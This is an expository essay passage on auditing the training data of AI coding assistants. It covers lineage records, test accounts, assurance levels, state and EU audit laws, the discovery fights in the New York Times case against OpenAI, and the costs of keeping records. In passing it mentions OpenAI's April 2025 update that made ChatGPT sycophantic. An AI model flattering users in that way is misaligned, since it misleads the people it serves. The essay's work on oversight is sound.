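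An outside auditor can run her own sessions with training allowed, and every one should appear in the log of candidates. If she ran 100 and finds only 97, she can ask what the missing three have in common. About 29 of the 100 should have entered training, since 200,000 of the 700,000 eligible candidates did.

Each session that the auditor ran with training switched off should have an entry in the lineage record that gives the reason for its exclusion but contains no text from the session. The function names she used in these sessions shouldn't appear anywhere in the training batch. Searching for the names can also help her find a session that entered training under the wrong session code, but she would miss a summary or rewrite that dropped them.

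The company must not be able to recognise the test accounts, or it could handle them more carefully than real ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, similarly calls for auditors to test models in environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests.

An auditor using test accounts can easily miss rare, random faults. Suppose the eligibility rule fails at random, and 400 sessions from users who refused training end up in R1's batch. About 1,400 such sessions must have passed the rule, because later rules keep only two in seven. If the auditor runs 299 sessions with training switched off and searches only the final batch, she has a 33% chance of finding any of them there. If she also checks the eligibility decision for each session, her chance of detecting the fault rises to 75%.

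Many faults are systematic, though. If the setting fails whenever someone changes it mid-session, a single test of that case will reveal the fault. The auditor should therefore use her test sessions to cover different countries, older versions of the editor, settings changed mid-session, and shared workspaces where one person has refused.

She can also compare totals. The billing system, which the company keeps for other reasons, should show about as many sessions as the candidate log. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing use to check that it matches what the company described. R1's manifest lists a billion tokens. If the cloud provider's bill covers enough computing for 1.3 billion, the auditor should ask about the rest. But 5,000 hidden sessions would add only 2.5% to R1, and the company could blame that on a restart after a machine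 failure.

### Re-running a stored filter

The auditor can check that the company applied its stated filter by running the stored quality classifier on a random sample of admitted and rejected candidates. An admitted example that scores below the 0.50 cutoff suggests that someone bypassed the classifier or used a looser one. If a candidate scores well above 0.50 but the log lists it as rejected for low quality, that suggests the company excluded it for some other reason. The auditor and the company should agree on a tolerance beforehand, because rounding on a different chip could turn 0.5001 into 0.4999.

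This test needs the text of rejected candidates, and the company keeps only a small sample of that text. If the company chooses the sample itself, it could keep only the rejections that look correct. It should instead hold all the text it lawfully may for a few hours, lodge its root, and choose what to save using a public random number drawn after the root is lodged. For users who refused training, the auditor can check only their training setting.

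### What each kind of evidence supports

A company might want an auditor to confirm several claims about its training data, and some are much easier to support than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Strength | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | The record, its hashes, and a root lodged with an outsider | Strong from the date of lodging | That the record was true when the company wrote it |
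| The log is complete | Test sessions traced forward; totals from other systems | Moderate for large gaps, weak for small ones | That nobody left out a few chosen records |
| The user had permitted training | History of the setting; version of the terms; ideally a signature from the user's device | Moderate, or strong with a signature | That the user understood the setting, or that other people in the session agreed |
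| The company applied the stated filter | Stored filter, re-run on random candidates | Strong for common faults | That the filter was a good one; anything missing from the log |
| The company used the stated reward | The user's click, the reward rule, and a replay of the step | Strong for replayed steps | That a real user clicked, and that the click reflected quality |
| This model used this data | Manifest, plus random replay as in Training Witnesses | Strong if many steps are false, weak if one or two are | What earlier checkpoints and the base model used |
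| A given user's data was not used | Every manifest behind the model, and the sources of all derived examples | Weak unless the log is complete | That no unrecorded copy entered training |
| The data did no harm | Retraining without the data, then comparing the models | Moderate for one named harm, very weak in general | Harms that nobody tested for |

People will probably care most about whether a company used their own data, and an auditor can rarely rule that out. To check checkpoint 412 for a user's sessions, she would have to search the manifest of every run it descends from, including runs by the company that made the base model. If she finds nothing, she can report that she found no record of the sessions. To report that the company never used them, she would also need to know that the manifests are complete and that the table linking accounts to session codes is correct.

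The last claim in the table, that the data was harmless, is more about the data's effects than about records. Even if the company retrained checkpoint 412 without a suspicious group of examples, the result would show only how that group affected one kind of behaviour. An auditor who signed off on the claim would be going far beyond her evidence.

### Assurance levels

These examples involve more access than most outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of safety and security claims made by companies with the most capable AI, based on secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes the access of the one below it and adds more.

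| Level | Length | Access related to training data | What an audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about training; several checkpoints to test | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training logs; parts of the training data; records of computing use | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
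| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data; detailed logs with cryptographic provenance, such as proof of training | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Cryptographic provenance here means hashes, signatures and proofs that tie the logs to particular data and computations. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's claims on trust, so they couldn't do the vouching test. At AAL-2 they could, because they can get samples of logs and data, but they would still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They would need AAL-3 to search every manifest for one user's sessions.

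In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. The dates look optimistic for training data because researchers have not yet shown that proof of training works on the largest models.

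Deeper access also exposes more of the company's secrets and its users' conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.

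The levels cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction. Such an audit could well examine a sycophantic update like OpenAI's. But training on the sessions of users who refused doesn't clearly fall under any of the four, so even an AAL-3 audit might not look for it unless the company had made a promise about it or someone raised the matter.

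A fast training loop also makes audit findings go out of date quickly. The auditor's result for R1 concerns checkpoint 412, which the company replaces five hours later. She could spread her 299 picks over a year's manifests, and a clean result would indicate an error rate of at most 1% for the year. But the sample would have only a 16% chance of including any record from a given cycle, so she would probably miss a filter that broke for an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues want findings to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions change. They would use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest and keep annual or twice-yearly reviews for slower matters, such as who approves releases. The invented company could have software vouch for a sample of records in every cycle, with the auditor choosing the random numbers used to pick them.

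### Credibility that an audit hasn't earned

Some critics worry that a clean audit makes a company look more trustworthy than the evidence warrants, because customers will see "independently audited" without reading which runs the auditor checked. In the invented case, the auditor examined R1 but not the run that produced Mini 1, the small model trained on checkpoint 412's responses. The company could advertise the clean result while most of its customers used Mini 1. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". They accept that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

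The problem is worse if the company chooses and pays its auditor, because an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the contract. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people who move between auditing and industry wait before taking up related work. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. The researchers also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

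The researchers recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. This safeguard is especially useful for lineage records. Without it, a company with bad records would do better to withhold them than to show them. The researchers also suggest looking for omissions by taking random samples of lineage records, protecting whistleblowers, and paying for information about what a company has hidden.

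These are sensible rules, but many depend on institutions that the paper proposes creating. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from greater demand for audits. Still, without an auditor, customers have only the company's account of itself. A narrow audit improves on that if the company states the audit's scope wherever it advertises the result.

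### Who can demand access now

Illinois has the first US law that requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but annual audits don't begin until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the audits apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, and that California and New York law had no equivalent requirement. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the act as part of a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

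The auditor has broad access to the developer's materials, but the audit's scope is narrow. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must supply everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the act, though it can impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements for an AI framework, the document that sets out how the developer manages serious risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the laws in Illinois, California and New York focus on the most severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

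An Illinois auditor might therefore see example-level records if the framework relied on them. If a developer had promised to filter weapon-making instructions out of the user conversations it trains on, the auditor could reasonably ask for a sample of those conversations and the filter's decisions. A user's complaint that the developer ignored a privacy setting would probably fall outside the audit. The user couldn't sue under the act either, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

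The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access through an API or to the source code. The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it, but a description of the data as a whole is enough. The Commission could ask for a sample of lineage records as further information, but the rules for general-purpose models don't expressly require providers to create them.

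In September 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to accept external auditors and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company. These auditors and evaluators can see individual training examples only if each company agrees to show them.

The Chinese standard on generative AI comes closer to example-level access than any of these, because its assessors look for the authorisation records of individual user inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs with no errors would rule out an error rate above about 0.3%, but finding the records is only the first step in vouching.

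### The search of OpenAI's training data

Courts can also force a company to open its data, as happened in a copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers later brought similar suits. OpenAI's opponents inspected the data with their own lawyers and experts, and they had more reason to be suspicious than a hired auditor would.

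In February 2024, the Times asked OpenAI for documents that included a list of every data sample in its training datasets. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, and instead offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which the plaintiffs could run their own searches. In a later motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain that the law firms representing the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city, so the work required many cross-country trips.

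OpenAI also provided two virtual machines for the search. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of them on 14 November 2024, after the legal teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. The plaintiffs' lawyers accepted that the erasure was an accident. Citing court documents, Yadav (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Shocking Blunder* that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work.

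OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The company says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. It also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. On either account, the inspectors had left their results on a machine that the other side's engineers could change. An auditor would be wise to keep at least her queries and a hash of the results somewhere else.

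The court later approved detailed rules for a related inspection, of data that Microsoft held and that had a role in post-training OpenAI's models. Post-training is the work done on a model after its initial training, and it is where companies typically use conversations and feedback. The rules in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) include these:

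- Inspections take place in a secure room from 8:30 a.m. to 5:00 p.m. on business days, with five days' notice. With prior notice, Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to let automated searches run around the clock.
- Inspectors show photo identification, sign a log and leave their phones and computers outside. Microsoft can watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- They may note statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy the training data into their notes.
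- They can request limited extracts for court papers, and Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object.
- If they want to load their own software or files, they normally have to submit them seven days ahead.

Under these rules, an auditor could vouch records, which mostly produces counts, such as 299 records checked and none false. She could also load a list of nonsense function names to trace her test sessions. But Microsoft only had to produce the data as it kept it in the ordinary course of business. If a company under similar rules had never recorded which session or filter an example came from, inspectors would have no lineage records to vouch.

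The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles or competed with them. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), they asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers agreed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

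Judge Wang had found that even conversations without any copied text were relevant to whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Judge Stein thought that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order gave users enough protection. The ruling also makes statistical sense, because if the publishers had received only the matching conversations, they couldn't have checked what OpenAI's search missed. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

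On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct. By their count, the fight over evidence had already taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. They say an OpenAI employee, questioned under oath for a second time that April, revealed that the company had been able to search its training data and logs all along. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or making them unsearchable by compressing them, replacing millions of the logs they had requested with others, and redacting the sample so heavily that it was unusable. *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) notes that the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders can't judge the most important evidence.

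In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the New York Times of trying to invade users' privacy. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI urged the judge to reject the sanctions request, arguing that it hadn't broken an order to preserve evidence or misrepresented its ability to search. OpenAI also says that the publishers' lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded a key study, and that the publishers withdrew the study after the court sided with OpenAI in October. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

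These disputes have revealed little to the public about what is in OpenAI's training data, but they have shown how an inspection can go wrong. If OpenAI did replace millions of logs in a way that made the sample less representative, any rate calculated from the 20 million logs could be wrong, and the sample's size wouldn't correct the error. An auditor could avoid some such disputes with a contract, signed before training starts, that specifies how long the company will keep its logs, which search tools the auditor will have, and who will draw the sample.

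## What the records and audits cost

A contract that obliges a company to keep logs for an auditor also obliges it to pay for storing them. The storage bill is the easiest cost to calculate. For the invented coding assistant, it rests on these assumptions:

- The assistant produces 1,000,000 candidate examples per cycle and runs 4.8 cycles a day, or about 1.75 billion candidates a year.
- Each candidate's lineage record takes up 1 KB.
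- Each candidate's text takes up 20 KB, because 5,000 tokens average about four characters each.
- The model has one trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. This is a realistic size, since Cursor's newer Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.
- Storage costs $0.02 per GB a month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* uses this rate for standard storage in one US region, and Akamai's *Object Storage Pricing* gives the same rate beyond the first 250 GB.

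| Kept for a year | Size | Monthly bill by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage records of all candidates | 1.75 TB | $35 |
| Text of all candidates | 35 TB | $700 |
| Every checkpoint, weights only | 3.5 PB | $70,000 |

The first year costs $210 for the records, $4,200 for the text and $420,000 for the checkpoints. Each total is about six times the final monthly bill because the data builds up evenly.

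The text could cost less or much more than this. The company shouldn't keep text from the 300,000 candidates per cycle whose users refused training, and leaving it out lowers the monthly bill to $490. But Composer 2.5 accepts up to 200,000 tokens at once, and if every candidate were that long, the text would cost $28,000 a month. Records also grow when an agent reads many web pages, because they need an address and a hash for each page. Even at 10 KB per record, they would cost only $350 a month.

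The checkpoint figure is too low for a company that wants to replay its training, because replay also needs the optimizer state. If the company stores each weight and the optimizer's two running averages for it at 4 bytes apiece, a checkpoint that can restart training takes up 12 TB instead of 2 TB. Keeping all of these checkpoints would cost $420,000 a month by the end of the year, or 12,000 times as much as the example records. Archive storage is much cheaper, but it has retrieval fees and a minimum term of 365 days. At Google Cloud's archive rate of about $0.0012 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) a month, the monthly bill would be about $23,500. Reading back one restartable checkpoint would cost about $560.

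The company also has to group its records into large files. Google charges $0.005 for every 1,000 files written, so a separate file for each record would add $8,760 a year, over 40 times the cost of storing the records. Amazon's storage service bills each file as at least 128 KB in some of its cheaper classes, according to AWS's price page, *Amazon S3*. With one record per file, the company would pay for 224 TB in those classes instead of 1.75 TB. Writing one large file per cycle avoids both problems, but erasing one user's records would then require rewriting every file that contains them.

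Storage prices may rise. ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* (2026) reports that the head of OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, expects memory and storage costs to keep pushing cloud prices up in 2027 and 2028. If prices doubled, the example records would still cost only $70 a month to store, though a full set of restartable checkpoints is expensive to keep.

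### The work of recording and checking

Labour costs far more than storing the records. Assuming four engineers took a year to build the system and each cost $300,000 including overheads, the work would cost $1.2 million, more than 5,000 times the first year's storage bill. The actual cost depends on how many systems the company already has. Meta needed several years just to catalogue its data assets, but a young company with a single training loop would have much less to catalogue.

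Ojewale and colleagues say that a company can add their audit trail with "modest effort", but they haven't timed the work in a company. They point out that a log with millions of entries needs software to summarise it and flag anomalies. The invented assistant adds 4.8 million records a day, so its engineers would also have to build or buy such software.

Documentation takes time from people outside engineering, who often delay it or leave parts out. The product teams that worked with Gebru and colleagues avoided some datasheet questions, and Meta made slow progress when it relied on system owners to report lineage. Software should therefore fill in every field it can, leaving people to record only their decisions and reasons. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype works roughly this way and can suggest recent model and dataset identifiers to someone entering an approval.

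The amount of writing depends mainly on what the company asks people to describe. If each of the assistant's seven rules changes twice a month, and each change takes two hours to explain and approve, the work takes 336 hours a year. Writing a datasheet by hand for every cycle, at four hours each, would take about 7,000 hours a year, more than three people's full-time work.

An auditor who checks 299 records at ten minutes each needs about 50 hours, which costs $15,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. To rule out 200 or more false examples in run R1, she would have to check nearly 3,000 records, which would take about 500 hours and cost $150,000. Ten minutes is a guess that allows less than two minutes for each of the six checks on a record, and the first few records will take much longer while she learns the company's systems. She also needs time to run test sessions, compare totals and agree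 on access. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' legal teams spent more than 150 hours searching training data in the first two weeks.

Software could do most of the vouching, since comparing hashes and looking up settings doesn't need a person. The auditor would then examine only the mismatches, such as a click whose time differs between two databases. She would also have to test the software, for example by giving it records she had falsified.

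### Approving rules instead of cycles

Having a person approve every checkpoint before release doesn't suit a five-hour loop. If a reviewer reads 200 of the 200,000 examples behind a checkpoint, at two minutes each, the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Adding that to every cycle would cut releases from 4.8 a day to about two, and the company would need reviewers day and night. The review would also catch little. If 200 of the 200,000 examples were bad, the reviewer would have only an 18% chance of reading even one.

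Waiting can also make the training data less useful. While checkpoint 412 awaits approval, users keep reacting to checkpoint 411, so their feedback is off-policy for the next update. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's training signal is noisy even with on-policy data, and that off-policy data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

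Alternatively, people can approve the admission rules and reward weights. The loop can continue on the old version of a rule while they review the new one, so a review can last a week without delaying any checkpoints. Software then compares each cycle's counts with the approver's predictions and blocks the release if, for example, the rejection rate for hard tasks is far higher than predicted. People also read a random sample of 299 examples a week from across all the cycles, which takes about ten hours. If they find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of that week's examples are bad.

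| | Approval of every cycle | Approval of rules, plus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Reading per week | About 96 hours | About 10 hours |
| Releases per day | About 2 | 4.8 |
| What can wait for a person | Every checkpoint | Changed rules, and cycles with unusual counts |
| Likely to miss | Faults in under 1% of a batch | Faults in a single cycle that leave the counts normal |

Approving rules works only if reviewers consider how the rules interact. Each of OpenAI's April 2025 changes to ChatGPT had looked beneficial on its own, so reviewers need to see the full set of rewards and weights as well as the latest change. Even then they will approve some bad rules. For example, a careful reviewer could easily have approved Cursor's filter for broken tool calls.

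The time pressure may ease as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect some users to return to an agent only every few hours or less often, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer. A company that waits longer for feedback may have more time to review each checkpoint.

### Sensitive data kept for longer

An auditor can vouch for the records only if the company keeps transcripts that it could otherwise delete after training. Coding transcripts can contain unreleased products, customers' data, and passwords that the filter missed. A year of transcripts, indexed by user and date, would be a valuable target for an attacker.

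This risk could easily cost more than storing the transcripts. If a theft would cost $10 million, and keeping text for a year instead of a month raised the annual chance of a theft by half a percentage point, the added risk would have an expected cost of $50,000 a year, compared with $4,200 for storage. The $10 million and the half point are invented figures, and a company would have trouble estimating either.

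Records can be sensitive even without any text. A list of times, programming languages and rejected edits shows when someone works and how often they disagree with the assistant. If an employer pays for the accounts, it might ask for this history to rank its programmers. Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting audit logs legitimise surveillance of workers or users. Their prototype doesn't address confidentiality, so a company using it would have to add encryption and access controls.

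An audit also gives more people access to the data. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This protects privacy, but a summary could leave out an important record, so auditors would need a way to check it against the originals.

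Courts can demand stored data as well. In the copyright case, judges ordered OpenAI to hand over samples totalling 108 million conversation logs, although the users who wrote them were not accused of anything. A company can't hand over conversations it has already deleted, so users who care about privacy have a reason to prefer short retention.

### Evidence against its owner

A company may also keep few records to protect itself. If 400 sessions from users who refused training enter a batch, and the company records only the batch total, none of those users can easily prove that their own session was included. With example-level records, a court could learn which users were affected, which checkpoint used their sessions, and who approved the faulty rule that let them in. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to record less. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence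 once it expects a lawsuit, but this duty to preserve evidence doesn't generally require it to have created detailed records beforehand.

The same worry can make records less useful even when a company keeps them. An employee who expects a hostile lawyer to read an approval entry may write only "improves quality" and discuss their doubts by phone.

Having no records is also risky. A company that knows which 400 sessions entered training can delete them, notify the users, and retrain from a checkpoint saved before those sessions were used. If it knows only that something went wrong during a particular month, it may have to discard all 144 checkpoints from that month. Good records can disprove a false accusation, and an auditor may treat missing records as evidence against the company.

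For many companies, though, I would not expect these benefits to outweigh the fear of lawsuits.

The companies with the worst records have the most to lose by improving them, but outside pressure could change their incentives. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. A company that needs a government contract or insurance would then have a commercial reason to keep evidence. A law that required records from every developer would go further, because no company could gain an advantage by keeping none.

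### Holding less data, in more than one place

Several measures reduce these costs, though each makes some later investigation harder.

Pseudonymous records limit the damage from a leak, as long as the thief doesn't also get the linking table. They offer less protection in court, since a judge can order the company to produce the table too.

**Split custody** means that no single organisation can read the stored text. The company encrypts the text and divides the key between itself and an outside custodian. If the key is 1011 (a real one is much longer), the company picks random digits, such as 0110, as its own share. It flips each digit of the key where its share has a 1 and sends the result, 1101, to the custodian. Neither share reveals anything about the key, but together they restore it. The company deletes the original key. This protects against a thief who breaks into one organisation,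 but not against a company that secretly keeps a copy. If the custodian loses its share, the text can't be recovered.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a looser division, in which a neutral party runs a shared ledger for several organisations. For records of a model's use, they suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller internal logs with stricter access controls.

**Short retention of content** means deleting text after, say, 30 days and keeping the hashes for years. Thirty days of text takes up 2.9 TB and costs $58 a month to store, while a year of hashes takes up 56 GB and costs about $1 a month. An auditor has to pick her sample within the 30 days, and the company sets those transcripts aside until she has finished. Some faults take longer than 30 days to find. OpenAI needed months to trace why its models mentioned goblins, and nobody can tell from a hash whether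 a deleted conversation mentioned one. The company may also be unable to keep to the 30-day limit during a lawsuit, because a court can order it to stop deleting data.

**Protected disclosure** would let a company show its records to an auditor or regulator while limiting how others could use them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research if auditors follow established best practices. They add that the safe harbors must not create a gap in liability. A sensible rule might protect the company's report of an error but not the underlying facts, so that an injured user could still sue and ask for the original records. If the protection were broader, a company could shield damaging evidence by giving it to its auditor.

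### Three designs

The invented company could choose among three levels of detail. The bills below are for the end of the first year. The two designs with example records include 30 days of text.

| Design | Monthly storage | Other costs | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per dataset or batch | Under $1 | A few weeks of engineering | Totals, dates and stated rules, but no individual's permission or reward |
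| One record per example, with hashes lodged outside | About $95 | About $1.2 million to build; 50 auditor hours per sample | For sampled examples: an unaltered record, the permission, the filter's decision, the reward and the place in the manifest |
| Example records with replayable training | About $420,000, or $12,600 with one restartable checkpoint a week | As above, plus computing for replay and longer retention of text | Also that the replayed steps used the listed examples and produced the recorded weights |

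Example records with hashes are the best value for answering complaints about consent or rewards. They cost far more to build than batch records, but a company can't answer such complaints from batch records at all. Replay is worth adding when an auditor has reason to suspect that the company trained on data missing from its manifest.

To repeat a training run, the company needs the text of the run's examples as well as the starting checkpoint. If it deletes text after 30 days, it can't replay anything older, however many checkpoints it has kept. Keeping the text of the admitted examples for a year would cost only $140 a month, but would expose users to all the privacy risks of long retention.

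The company can avoid most of this by replaying soon after training. Training Witnesses replays steps during the run. In Liu and Sharma's largest test, replaying 1% of steps made training at most 19% longer. But in a short run like R1, reliably catching one false step would nearly double the computation.

A cheaper check is to replay one whole run a week, which adds about 3% to the computation. The company submits its records after each run, and a public random draw then decides whether to replay that run. The company keeps the starting checkpoint and the text until the draw, so it stores only one or two restartable checkpoints at a time, for at most about $480 a month. The first exact replay will expose a company that cheats in every run, but one that cheats in only a single run has a 97% chance of escaping detection.

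Few of these costs come from measurements. The storage rates are published prices, and Liu and Sharma measured their overhead, but only on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. The five-hour cycle is Cursor's own figure. The sizes of the records and transcripts are assumptions that any company could check against its own data in an afternoon. The engineering cost, the auditor's ten minutes and the cost of a theft are guesses, and they affect the total much more than storage prices do. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether the prospect of an audit changes how developers behave. Such experiments would help show what a company gets for its money.
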